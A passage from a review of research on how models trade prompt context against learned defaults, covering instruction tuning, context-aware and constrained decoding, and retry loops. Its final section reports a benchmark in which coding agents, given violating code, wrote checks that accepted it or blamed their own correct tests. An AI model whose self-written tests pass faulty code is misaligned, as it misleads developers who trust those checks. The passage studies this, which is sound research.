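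Kim and colleagues warn that removing duplicates too aggressively could harm a model's ability to use both sources, but their warning applies to facts repeated within a document, not to copies of whole documents. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) tested exact copies that made up 10% of the training tokens. At the largest scale and the most harmful number of repeats, the model did only as well as one trained without repetition on about two-thirds of the computation. A filter that removes copied pages but leaves repeated facts within a page should avoid most of this loss.

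### The rise and fall of context use in instruction tuning

Instruction tuning is supposed to make a model follow the prompt more closely, and at first it does. In *Context-Parametric Inversion*, Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2024) tested Llama 2 7B repeatedly while tuning it on TULU, a general collection of instructions and answers. They used altered biographies, invented world events and the quotations from Memo Trap to create prompts that conflicted with what the model had already learned. The share of answers that followed the prompt rose from 30% to 60%, then fell to about 35%. Meanwhile, average scores on ordinary tests of maths, knowledge and reading kept rising.

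The same rise and fall appeared in Mistral 7B and Pythia-6.9B, and with two other tuning sets, Alpaca and UltraChat. Telling the model to give priority to the prompt did not prevent the fall.

Some training examples require the model to use the prompt, such as ranking players from a table of scores. Others can be answered from memory, such as naming the country Lionel Messi plays for when the prompt contains an overview of his career. Early in tuning, the model does badly on examples that require the prompt, so these have the most influence on its weights. As it improves on them, their influence shrinks and the examples it could already answer matter more. Relying on memory reduces the remaining error on those it could already answer.

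A small invented example shows the effect. Let a be the weight the model gives to the passage and 1 − a the weight it gives to memory. The correct answer leads its rival by

m = a·u + (1 − a)·v

where u is the support from the passage and v the support from memory. With the usual loss, log(1 + e^(−m)), each example pushes a by an amount proportional to

(u − v) / (1 + e^m)

Suppose the model can answer the first example only with the passage (u = 4, v = 0) but can answer the second from what it has already learned (u = 2, v = 6).

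| Weight on the passage, a | Push from the example that needs it | Push from the known example |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | +1.605 | −0.015 |
| 0.75 | +0.190 | −0.190 |
| 0.90 | +0.106 | −0.333 |

At first, the example that needs the passage has over 100 times as much influence on the weight as the known example. Their effects balance when the weight reaches 0.75, and if it rises above that, the known example lowers it again.

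With small steps, though, the weight a would rise to 0.75 and stay there. It falls here only if a large step overshoots that value. For example, adding half of the combined push moves a from 0.10 to about 0.90, and the next step brings it back to about 0.79. The proof in Goyal and colleagues is similarly limited, since it covers only the first two updates of a one-layer model at a suitable learning rate.

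The fall lasts only if the balance point itself moves. The researchers also prove that tuning can make the model memorise answers it originally needed the passage for. If memorisation raises v from 0 to 3 in the first example, the balance point drops from 0.75 to about 0.32. But on the quotations, Llama 2's use of the prompt peaked well before it had seen the whole tuning set once. Memorising one example's answer rarely helps with a different example, so memorisation probably doesn't explain the early part of the fall.

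The experiments count against several simpler explanations. To check whether the model had learned new facts about the test subjects, the researchers removed the 5% of Alpaca examples that mentioned countries or capitals, then tested it on false capitals. Its use of the prompt still fell. It also fell when they kept only the roughly 30% of examples that came with a passage, and when they tuned the model on SQuAD, a reading test in which every passage contains the answer. A shortage of passages therefore can't be the whole cause. Ordinary overfitting is unlikely because the model's use of the prompt peaked so early, and general forgetting is unlikely because other scores kept rising.

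Removing the quarter of examples that the model could answer best without the passage prevented most of the fall on both Alpaca and SQuAD. This result is the strongest evidence for the explanation because the removal changes the suspected cause directly. The smaller amount of data is unlikely to be responsible, since keeping only 30% of Alpaca had not prevented the fall.

Kim and colleagues also tuned Pythia-6.9B on TULU, and their result seems to contradict this one. Memorised answers fell from 87% to 18% after tuning, while in-context answers rose from 5% to 78%. OLMo-7B changed in the same direction. However, comparing only the start and end of tuning can't reveal a peak in between, and Llama 2 also finished slightly above its starting point. If the result depends on when tuning stops, that could be one reason Fouilhé and colleagues found no consistent effect of post-training.

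### Chat roles and overlooked text

Instruction tuning can also make a model overlook text that doesn't conflict with what it has learned. In *On the loss of context-awareness in general instruction fine-tuning*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024) tested eight open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters by hiding a sentence in a long irrelevant text and asking for the information in that sentence. Most models did worse after instruction tuning when the prompt used the normal chat format, which has markers that separate the user's text from the assistant's.

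Performance recovered without those markers, and some models did better than they had before tuning. Llama 2 13B Chat found 92.1% of the key words with the markers and 95.8% without them. Tuning had evidently not removed the model's ability to find the sentence.

The markers also reduced the attention models gave to the user's text. When the researchers increased this attention in Llama 2 13B Chat, the score rose to 93.8%, recovering a little under half of the loss. On DROP, a harder reading test that involves arithmetic, the same change lowered the score from 46.2 to 45.8. Reduced attention therefore accounts for some of the problem, but increasing it everywhere can lower performance on other tasks.

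This is a failure to read, not an override, because the model has no memorised answer that competes with the hidden sentence. As with long prompts, though, it can look like an override in a conflict test. Plain-text tests, such as the capitals test, won't detect this effect.

Wang and colleagues, like Goyal's team, trace the problem to training examples that don't need the user's text. By their measure, only 10% to 23% of the instructions in three popular tuning sets depended strongly on that text. They added a marker to the strongly dependent instructions during tuning, then added the same marker to test prompts to make the model rely more on the user's text.

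The marker raised SQuAD scores in all nine combinations of model and tuning set, by 0.2 to 2.9 points. Llama 2 7B tuned on ShareGPT conversations gained the most on the hidden-sentence test, rising from 33.8% to 70.1%, but its rating for general conversation fell from 6.5 to 5.7 out of 10. Conversation ratings fell in three of the nine combinations and rose in the other six.

### Tuning with and without supporting text

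If tuning on examples that don't need a passage weakens the passage's influence, tuning on useful passages should strengthen it. In *Instruction Tuning with and without Context*, Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026) tuned three models on the same 29,000 examples, once with supporting passages and once without. The table gives the models' scores on test questions that came with passages. One of the eleven tests, the conflict test, uses passages altered to give false answers and counts a model's answer as correct if it follows the passage.

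| Base model | All 11 tests: tuned without passages | Tuned with passages | Conflict test: tuned without | Tuned with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 52.9 | 59.2 | 54.1 | 75.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.7 | 61.5 | 60.7 | 72.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 60.2 | 66.5 | 58.2 | 71.0 |

The models tuned with passages did worse when they had to answer from memory. To find out why, the researchers also tuned models on false facts. The models tuned without passages learned the false facts more firmly and forgot more of the true ones. A passage lets a model get a training example right without storing the answer, so the example changes its memory less.

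In *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch*, Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026) separate the effect of useful information from that of longer prompts. They tuned Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on exam questions in health, economics, law and psychology. Every training question came with eight documents, of which zero, four or eight were from the question's own field. Models tuned with more relevant documents did better when the test documents supported the right answer, but worse when there were no documents or the documents supported a wrong answer.

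To check whether the drop without documents came from the change in format, the researchers also tested every model with eight irrelevant documents. Models tuned on eight relevant documents still scored 3.7 to 7.5 points below those tuned on none. This suggests the first group had stored less knowledge, as in Lee's experiment.

A model that repeats a false answer from a passage passes Lee's conflict test but fails Uzunoglu's. The lower scores without any passage are a loss by either standard.

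Uzunoglu and colleagues also tried tuning only the attention blocks or only the feed-forward blocks. Attention-only tuning worked better when the models had supporting documents, but it made them easier to mislead. Feed-forward-only tuning preserved more accuracy without documents. These results support the idea that tuning can improve how models use documents and how they store knowledge through partly different components, though the team tested this only on the smaller models.

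The same trade-off may begin in pretraining. Researchers trained models with up to 750 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of long books, cut into windows of 512 to 32,768 tokens. Scores on knowledge and language understanding peaked at windows of about 2,048 tokens and then fell. On a separate test of text prediction, error fell and then rose as the windows of coherent text got longer, but it hardly changed when the long windows were filled with unrelated 512-token pieces. Useful distant text therefore seems to cause both the early benefit and the later harm. However, these models were very small and the test questions averaged 65 to 135 tokens, so the best window for a commercial model could be much longer.

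In Lee's tests, training on an equal mix of examples with and without passages gave the most balanced single model. Keeping two models and sending each question to the appropriate one did slightly better, averaging 56.7 compared with 55.6.

Training on written passages also helped somewhat with images. When Lee and colleagues built vision-language models from their tuned language models, those tuned with passages scored 1.4 to 4.2 points higher on AMBER, a test for invented details in image descriptions. The gain was under one point on POPE, which tests whether models can tell if particular objects are present. These results don't show whether the models would correctly count the legs in a picture of a five-legged dog.

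### Diffusion models outside their training range

In *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested whether an image model trained only on usual sizes or positions can draw others. They trained small diffusion models from scratch on simple shapes, supplying the requested size, position, angle or number directly. They then requested values inside and outside the training range. The table gives average accuracy ± the standard deviation between training runs.

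| Skill | Training range | New values inside the range | Values outside the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Radius of 5 to 20 pixels | 96.8 | 51.5 ± 7.5 |
| Position | Up to 18 pixels from the centre on each axis | 97.4 | 29.7 ± 16.8 |
| Rotation | 45° to 315° | 100 | 68.0 ± 28.9 |
| Count | 2 to 7 objects | – | 52.5 ± 34.5 |

Every skill reached 100% on the values used in training. Outside that range, results varied greatly between runs that differed only in random seed, the number that sets the random choices in training. The researchers trained ten models for rotation. Four were accurate at every new angle, with an average error below 2°, and three had errors of 8° to 15°. The other three failed badly near 0°, the angle furthest from the training range.

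The 68% average therefore describes few of the individual models. From a single run, the researchers might have concluded either that diffusion models learn rotation as a general rule or that they don't. The other skills had only three runs each, and in one of the counting runs the model failed on every new number except zero.

Most of these failures don't look like overrides. If the model returned the nearest familiar size, it would draw a circle with a radius of 20 pixels when asked for 30. Its circles were closer to the requested size than the nearest familiar size was, at every radius outside the training range except a radius of one pixel. When asked for unfamiliar positions, it sometimes drew several circles. The training sizes were also equally common, so no single size was a strong default. A closer test of an override would train a model mostly on one size, include a few examples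 of others, and then ask for the rare ones.

Increasing the training set from 10,000 to 80,000 images from the same range made no clear difference to any skill outside that range. A model with about 306 million parameters did better than one with 22 million on count and position, but slightly worse on size and rotation.

Training on more varied combinations helped models combine familiar features in new ways. The researchers trained models on some pairings of colour and shape and tested them on the rest, keeping the total number of images at about 15,000. About 40% of the new pairings were correct when each shape appeared with an average of two colours in training, and all were correct when the average was six or more. Covering more combinations helped with most pairs of skills, but models still combined shape and count poorly even when training covered 75% of the possible combinations.

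One unusual requirement can also make a model less accurate on familiar ones. In a model that controlled size, position, shape and colour, an unfamiliar position lowered accuracy on familiar shapes from 100% to 32%, while accuracy on colour stayed at 100%. An unfamiliar size had no such effect on the other features. A wrong shape in an unusual place therefore doesn't necessarily mean the model has a strong expectation about that shape.

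### Retraining models to follow the prompt

Counterfactual training, the most direct remedy for language models, adds examples in which the passage contradicts what the model has already learned and the correct answer comes from the passage. Goyal and colleagues added passages with swapped names to the Alpaca dataset, increasing its size by 10%. Llama 2 then improved clearly on altered biographies, which closely resemble the added examples, but not on altered quotations. When they increased the TULU dataset by only 1%, the gain on biographies was minimal.

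On Alpaca, the additions also reduced the SQuAD score from 76% to 62%. The researchers attribute this to the new examples discouraging factual answers, whereas SQuAD's passages agree with the facts. If so, the model had partly learned to avoid answers that matched its earlier training, because a model that had only learned to answer from the passage would do well whether or not the passage agreed with the facts.

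Kim and colleagues shifted the balance between prompt and memory in either direction by briefly tuning a model on text about 1,000 invented people. Error-free text made the model rely more on the prompt, and text with errors made it rely more on memory, especially for facts it had learned with high confidence. The tuning and test data had the same form, so this result doesn't show that the change would carry over to quotations or code.

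Preference training compares two answers to the same prompt, one faithful to the passage and one from memory. (The method for matching poses and depth maps more closely used a related comparison.) Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, minimises

−log σ(β[log(p_f / q_f) − log(p_m / q_m)])

Here p_f and p_m are the model's current probabilities for the faithful and memorised answers, q_f and q_m are the probabilities before training, and β sets how strongly changes from q to p affect the loss. At the start of training, the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. With β = 1, doubling the faithful answer's probability and halving the memorised one's reduces the loss to 0.22.

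Reinforcement learning instead has the model write its own answers, scores them and makes the high-scoring ones more likely. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) compares a preference method, Context-DPO, with a reinforcement learning method, CANOE. The table shows the percentage of answers that exactly matched the reference answer.

| Model and training | ConFiQA, simple questions | ConFiQA, several conflicts | FaithEval | SQuAD |
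|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, unchanged | 49.0 | 22.5 | 53.1 | 46.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Context-DPO | 76.7 | 67.7 | 53.7 | 45.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, CANOE | 77.7 | 74.2 | 56.3 | 49.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, unchanged | 64.2 | 50.2 | 23.8 | 44.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, Context-DPO | 63.9 | 50.1 | 24.0 | 44.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, CANOE | 86.5 | 81.7 | 60.2 | 53.4 |

Context-DPO greatly improved Llama on ConFiQA, a test that the same researchers introduced with the method. On FaithEval, whose conflicts take a different form, Llama gained less than one point. Qwen's scores changed so little with Context-DPO that the training seems hardly to have affected the model, so they are weak evidence of whether preference training can work on Qwen.

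CANOE improved every score in the table, including SQuAD, so it avoided the loss that counterfactual training caused in Llama 2. Its 36-point gain for Qwen on FaithEval partly reflects how answers were worded, because the gain was about 15 points on a more lenient score that gives credit for overlapping words. The comparison also leaves out how well the trained models answer without a passage, where Lee and Uzunoglu found losses.

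These figures come from the developers of a competing method, ProbeRAG, which scored higher than both on all four tests. ProbeRAG filters out irrelevant sentences, uses a probe to find statements that contradict the model's memory, and marks them in the prompt. It then trains the model with

loss = (1 − λ) · answer loss + λ · average(1 − attention to marked words)

where λ sets the importance of attention. Llama reached 87.7% on questions with several conflicts, compared with 74.2% for CANOE, though some of that gain may come from the filtering. The probe detects disagreement and doesn't check which side is right. The training would therefore presumably also draw a model's attention to the advice about treating toothache with sandpaper.

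## Prompts, decoding rules and output checks

Most users can reword a request, even though they can't retrain a model or adjust its attention heads. Anyone who runs a model can also change how it selects tokens and check its outputs. Rewording a prompt only shifts the probabilities of possible outputs. Contrastive decoding shifts these probabilities further in a chosen direction, constrained decoding makes some outputs impossible, and a checking loop rejects finished outputs that fail a test.

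### Changing the prompt

The easiest fix is to restate the constraint and say that it takes priority. *Two Views, Two Strengths* (Lee, Park and Lim, 2026) tests this on six open models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. The standard prompt was an instruction to answer using the passage, and the stricter prompt was an instruction to follow the passage even when it contradicted the model's own knowledge. The stricter prompt raised the average score from 56.9 to 60.3 on NQ-Swap and from 63.6 to 64.8 on FaithEval.

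Telling a model to rely on the prompt helps on some tasks but not others. Li and colleagues tried this instruction when they tested JuICE. Llama 3 8B's score rose from 18.5% to 33.4% on NQ-Swap, but fell from 24.5% to 23.9% on proverbs with altered endings. The proverb task already states the required ending, so the instruction adds little.

Repeating the passage is another option. Sun and colleagues compared it with adding an explanation of about the same length. On questions that models had to answer from the passage alone, repetition helped about as much as the explanation or more. It also hurt performance less when models had to answer from memory. In their remaining mistakes, models tended to give whichever answer appeared most often in the prompt, so repetition makes sense only if the user trusts the passage.

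Warning a model about a tempting answer weakens that answer's influence without removing it. *Answer-Centric or Reasoning-Driven?* (2025) supplied reference answers in the prompt and compared a mild warning that they might be wrong with a flat statement that they were. Both lowered accuracy, a sign that models used the answers less, but DeepSeek-R1 still scored 51.3% after the flat statement. This evidence is indirect because the tempting answer came from the prompt instead of training. Warnings about learned defaults also had modest effects, up to 13 points on Jang's altered maths problems and about 4 points on the edited images in CounterCount.

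Solved examples don't reliably displace a default either. *MatheMagic* (2025) changes the rules of arithmetic and shows models examples of the new rules. They still gave the standard answer more often than chance would explain, and weaker models did so even after many examples. The smallest, Qwen2.5 0.5B, gave the most standard answers with 32 examples. *MatheMagic* attributes this to confusion, but the model's badly formatted replies also fell from 61.5% to 20.1%, so more replies could count as standard answers.

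Asking a model to review its output seems to work better when the prompt names what to check. Asking vision-language models to double-check their counts added only 2.7 points, whereas the self-check for library updates, which listed specific faults, accounted for most of a 7.5-point gain. *Examining Vision Language Models through Multi-dimensional Experiments with Vision and Text Features* (2025) reports that directing two open models to particular areas of an image can remove the counting bias, though the user then has to know where to look.

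### Context-aware decoding

Context-aware decoding, or CAD, runs the model with and without the supplied context and favours the tokens that the context makes more likely. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, define the new probability of a token y as

p_new(y) ∝ p(y | c, x)^(1+α) / p(y | x)^α

where c is the context, x is the question and α sets the strength. At α = 0 this is ordinary decoding. By Bayes' rule, it is also the earlier formula for weighing a constraint against a prior, with w = 1 + α. Classifier-free guidance has the same form.

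Suppose the default has a probability of 0.6 with the context and 0.9 without it, while the required answer has 0.3 and 0.01. With α = 1, their scores are

default: 0.6² / 0.9 = 0.4

required: 0.3² / 0.01 = 9

The required answer gets 9 / 9.4, or about 96%, of the two answers' combined weight, compared with 33% under ordinary decoding and 77% at α = 0.5. The context had already made the required answer thirty times more likely, and CAD applies that factor twice.

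The division can also promote nonsense. A token with a probability of 0.001 with the context and 0.000001 without it would score 0.001² / 0.000001 = 1, more than the default. To prevent this, some versions consider only tokens that are fairly likely under the full prompt.

In 2023, setting α = 1 produced large gains on knowledge conflicts. LLaMA-30B rose from 9.6% to 37.7% on NQ-Swap and from 25.8% to 50.6% on Memo Trap. It also improved on questions with unaltered passages, from 23.8% to 34.0%. The 11-billion-parameter FLAN-T5, which had been trained on those questions, fell from 85.5% to 82.5%.

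### When the passage is wrong or unnecessary

The formula does not account for whether the passage is true. If the answer with probability 0.3 in the example came from a false passage, CAD would give that false answer 96% of the weight.

In *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware*, Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026) found out which facts each model knew, then gave it true or false passages. The table shows the percentage of exactly correct answers for four base models. Adaptive Regime Routing (ARR) is the researchers' own method.

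| Model | False passage, right memory: ordinary | CAD | ARR | True passage, wrong memory: ordinary | CAD | ARR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 4.5 | 0.8 | 33.3 | 59.5 | 21.8 | 75.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 5.3 | 0.3 | 22.5 | 91.3 | 70.5 | 88.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.0 | 0.3 | 15.8 | 89.5 | 25.8 | 85.8 |
| Llama 2 13B | 1.8 | 0.5 | 17.0 | 86.5 | 66.0 | 84.3 |

Ordinary decoding already followed nearly every false passage, so CAD could do little further harm there. More surprisingly, CAD made answers much worse when the passage was right and the model's memory was wrong, which is the case it was designed to fix. With CAD, Llama 3 tended to keep writing after it had given the answer, Qwen2.5 stopped too soon (for example, at "Greenland" instead of "Greenland shark"), and Mistral sometimes produced rows of underscores. CAD boosts every token that the context favours, including those that determine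 where an answer ends.

Strict scoring exaggerates the damage, but Llama 3's score also fell from 70.8 to 41.1 on a measure that credits overlapping words. On Natural Questions with its usual passages, CAD cut Llama 3's accuracy from 31.6% to 14.8%, although Shi's team had found a gain for the older LLaMA models. Both studies used α = 1, so the strength of CAD can't explain why their results differ.

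ARR can lower the weight on the context, w, as well as raise it. It sets w above 1 if the model's top token is more probable with the passage than without it, and below 1 otherwise. The more the two sets of probabilities differ, the further w moves from 1. This preserved some correct answers from memory, but the claim that it does no harm elsewhere is too strong. Three of the four models did slightly worse than with ordinary decoding when the passage was right and memory was wrong, and Qwen2.5 dropped from 60.4% to 48.4% on Natural Questions.

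ARR treats confidence as a sign of reliability, which can make an override worse. In the worked example, the top token has a probability of 0.6 with the context and 0.9 without it, so ARR favors the prediction from memory. If all the remaining tokens are counted as one, w is about 0.85, and the required answer's share falls from 33% to 22%.

CAD can also fail when the passage and the model's memory agree. In *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding*, Tao and Agrawal (2026) asked a model who played Dumbledore after the first actor died and supplied a passage naming Michael Gambon. The answer was also in the model's memory, and ordinary decoding got it right, but CAD gave the first actor, Richard Harris. An example with invented probabilities shows how this can happen. If the right answer has a probability of 0.9 with the passage and 0.95 without it, and a wrong answer has 0.05 and 0.001, CAD scores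 the right answer 0.85 and the wrong one 2.5.

Their method copies the no-context choice when the two runs nearly agree and the no-context run is confident. Otherwise it uses the passage, falling back on a contrastive rule when the run with the passage is unsure. Other methods vary α from token to token, because a fixed α overcorrects when the sources agree and undercorrects in subtle conflicts. AdaCAD sets α according to how far the two runs differ, and *CoCoA* (2025) adds measures of the model's confidence. In Jiang's tests, CoCoA still did much worse than ordinary decoding on average.

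### Contrasting the instruction and the passage separately

Removing the passage from a prompt usually means rewording the instruction to use it, so CAD's comparison changes two things at once. Lee and colleagues change them one at a time. Their method, factorized contrastive decoding (FCD), scores each token as

ℓ + 1.0(ℓ − ℓ_D) + 0.5(ℓ − ℓ_E)

Here ℓ is the token's log-probability under the real prompt. ℓ_D is its log-probability when the instruction is reversed, to ignore the passage and use memory, and ℓ_E is its log-probability when the passage is swapped for one from a different question. Swapping the passage changed the probabilities much more than reversing the instruction. But the instruction mattered mainly when the passage contradicted memory, so FCD can emphasise the instruction with less risk to ordinary questions.

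The table gives average scores for the same six models. The ordinary passages include the original versions of those in NQ-Swap.

| Decoding method | Altered passages | Ordinary passages | ConFiQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 60.3 | 74.7 | 63.1 |
| CAD | 68.1 | 72.6 | 66.6 |
| AdaCAD | 63.4 | 74.8 | 65.7 |
| Contrast with another passage only | 66.1 | 74.4 | 67.8 |
| Contrast with opposite instruction only | 66.0 | 74.7 | 69.4 |
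| FCD | 67.4 | 75.5 | 70.3 |

CAD gained slightly more than FCD on altered passages, but it turned 7.1% of correct answers on ordinary passages into wrong ones, compared with 3.7% for FCD. FCD needs about 3.1 times as much computation as ordinary sampling. It raised the NQ-Swap score from 60.3 to 66.8 even when the prompt already included the strict instruction, so it adds to the gain from a better prompt.

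The choice of contrasting prompt also affects accuracy on Memo Trap. Accuracy rose from 66.0% to 69.1% when the contrasting prompt had no instruction, and to 72.7% when it requested the famous ending. Requesting an ending from an unrelated quotation worked almost as well, at 72.0%, so the method can be used without knowing the default ending.

### Contrastive decoding with images

For questions about pictures, the second run uses a degraded picture or none at all. *CONCOR* (2026) gives the general formula for a token's score as (1 + α)z − αz⁻, where z comes from the original input and z⁻ from the degraded one. *MAD* (2026) explains that a token that depends on the picture should lose support when the picture is degraded, while a guess based on language habits should keep most of it.

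That reasoning may not hold in practice. *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (2026) finds that the adjustment carried no information about whether a question would lead a model to invent an object. It attributes the reported gains to a change in decoding behaviour and recommends comparing such methods with greedy decoding and with meaningless adjustments. The paper's finding is about invented objects, not altered counts, but the same controls would be useful for both.

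*Think Bright, Diffuse Nice* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to image generation from examples. A vision-language model receives example pictures with captions, followed by a new word such as "purple", and writes a description for a diffusion model to draw. If the examples show apples, the model may describe a red apple instead of a purple one. The method contrasts the full prompt with one that omits the new word, and adds a hint that the final text is the most important clue. With two examples per prompt, accuracy rose from 53.6% to 69.3%, from 31.2% to 56.3% and from 58.6% to 68.3% in three models. These gains are for the hint and the decoding rule together.

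### Constrained decoding

Contrastive decoding makes a violation less likely, but constrained decoding can rule one out. Before each token, a program works out which tokens could still lead to a valid output. It sets the probability of all the others to zero and rescales the rest:

q(v) = p(v) / (total probability of the allowed tokens)

*ChopChop* (2025) calls unfinished text completable if at least one continuation would satisfy the rule. The decoding program must keep the text completable at every step. The rule may be a grammar, a type requirement or a schema, which lists the fields an output must contain and the values they can take. If the program checks the rule correctly, every finished output obeys it.

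*Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (2026) tested five small models, which produced valid output 78.6% to 92.9% of the time without constrained decoding and 100% of the time with it. Constrained decoding fixed faults such as missing fields and numbers written as text, but not failures to understand the instruction. Of the two tools the paper tested, one took 4 to 8 milliseconds to prepare each schema and the other averaged 2 to 4.9 seconds.

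To see what the guarantee covers, suppose the recipe assistant from the kelvin example controls an oven through `set_oven(temperature, unit)`. The recipe needs 180 °C, so the correct call is `set_oven(453, "K")`.

| Rule | A call it still allows | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A number, then "C", "F" or "K" | `set_oven(180, "C")` | The user asked for kelvin |
| The unit must be "K" | `set_oven(180, "K")` | This is −93 °C |
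| The number must also be from 350 to 550 | `set_oven(400, "K")` | This is 127 °C, too cool for the recipe |

In the second row, the model may choose 180 because Celsius is the unit it would most likely write next, and the number is already fixed when the rule forces "K". Putting the unit first could help. Renaming the first field `temperature_kelvin` could also help, since a field's name comes before its value and influences it (*Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding*, 2026).

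Real function calls fail in similar ways. *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (2026) reports calls that satisfied their schema but used a permitted value that was wrong for the request or left out an optional argument the model could have inferred. A strict format may also cause errors. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) argues that small models sometimes need to write out intermediate steps, and a rigid schema gives them no suitable place to do so.

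Banning the default answer doesn't guarantee the required one. If the default has 90% of the probability, a different wrong answer 8% and the required answer 2%, removing the default raises the required answer to only 20%. If a library function has been removed, a ban would stop the model from calling it, but the model could still make up a call to another function that doesn't exist.

Continuous outputs such as paths have no tokens to remove. Liang and colleagues give a traffic example in which guidance during sampling reduced violations but made a car accelerate abruptly and nearly collide with another. They fine-tune the model instead.

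### Generate, check and retry

A checking loop tests the model's finished output without changing the model. For code, the loop runs tests on it. For images, it can run a detector and compare the boxes it finds with those in the request. If the output fails, the model tries again.

When attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n tries is

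1 − (1 − p)^n

If each try succeeds independently with probability p = 0.3, five tries produce at least one success 83% of the time. But a strong prior can make the same request fail repeatedly. Suppose half of all requests succeed with probability 0.6 per try, and the other half never succeed because the model always produces its default. The average success rate per try is still 0.3, but five tries succeed on only 49% of requests, and no number of tries can raise that above 50%. For example, if an image model draws the cat chasing the mouse even when the prompt asks for the mouse to chase the cat, trying again helps little.

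Retries in the same conversation add a further link, because the failed answer stays in the prompt. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) warns that earlier responses affect later ones, and that independence needs justification however many tests a researcher runs. A better estimate starts with separate samples for each request. If c of n samples pass, the estimated chance that a set of k contains a success is

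1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) describes this standard measure and stresses that the n samples must be separate attempts, not separate tests of one attempt. Averaging the estimates over requests exposes those on which the model always fails.

The check can be wrong as well. Suppose it accepts 95% of correct outputs and 20% of incorrect ones. If 30% of attempts are correct, the check accepts a correct output on 28.5% of attempts and an incorrect one on 14%. An accepted output is therefore correct 67% of the time, however many retries the loop allows. If a stronger prior reduces correct attempts to 5%, an accepted output is correct only 20% of the time, so passing the check is weaker evidence of correctness on requests where the model fails more often.

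A model used to check outputs may have the same prior as the generator. Vo and colleagues found that vision-language models usually count four legs on a five-legged animal, so a checker like this could keep rejecting correct pictures of one. Models that judge text have a similar weakness. Sun and colleagues found that, on 50 answers to questions involving knowledge conflicts, GPT-4o agreed with human graders less than the humans agreed with each other (a Cohen's kappa of 0.79 against 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement).

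### Checks written by coding agents

Coding agents can write their own tests, but a test helps only if it reflects the specification. In October 2026, *SpecGuardBench* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how well agents' tests meet this condition, using 291 specifications from 13 real software projects. Each agent received a specification, the project and a working implementation, then wrote checks and a set of inputs to run them on.

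The researchers ran the checks on code that violated the specification, the original code and valid alternatives. A set of checks counted as faithful if it rejected the violating code and accepted the original code and the alternatives. The last two columns come from 100 of the tasks, on which the researchers also repeated the test with the violating code as the example. All figures are percentages of tasks.

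| Agent and model | Caught the violation | Rejected valid code | Faithful | Faithful, correct example | Faithful, violating example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.6-sol | 81.8 | 23.0 | 61.9 | 65 | 46 |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 5 | 65.3 | 20.6 | 50.2 | 52 | 21 |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 66.7 | 26.8 | 45.0 | 52 | 28 |
| OpenCode, GLM-5.3 | 74.2 | 15.1 | 62.9 | 68 | 39 |

The violations were deliberately hard to catch, since each had already passed the project's existing tests. Detection rates were therefore lower than they would be for obvious bugs. Agents also rejected valid code in 15% to 27% of tasks, which this difficulty doesn't explain. In those cases, the checks required details that appeared in the example but not in the specification.

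The last column is the most worrying for a checking loop. If a model reverts to a familiar interface and an agent then writes tests from the resulting code, the tests may treat the override as correct. With a violating example, Claude Opus 5's detection rate fell from 66% to 33% and GLM-5.3's from 75% to 44%. When their checks rejected the example, these two agents mostly concluded that the checks were wrong. GPT-5.6-sol and DeepSeek-V4-Pro usually blamed the code. They detected violations about as often as before, but rejected the original, correct code much more often. Having agents write the checks before they see any code might avoid this, but SpecGuardBench doesn't test that approach because it always supplies an implementation.
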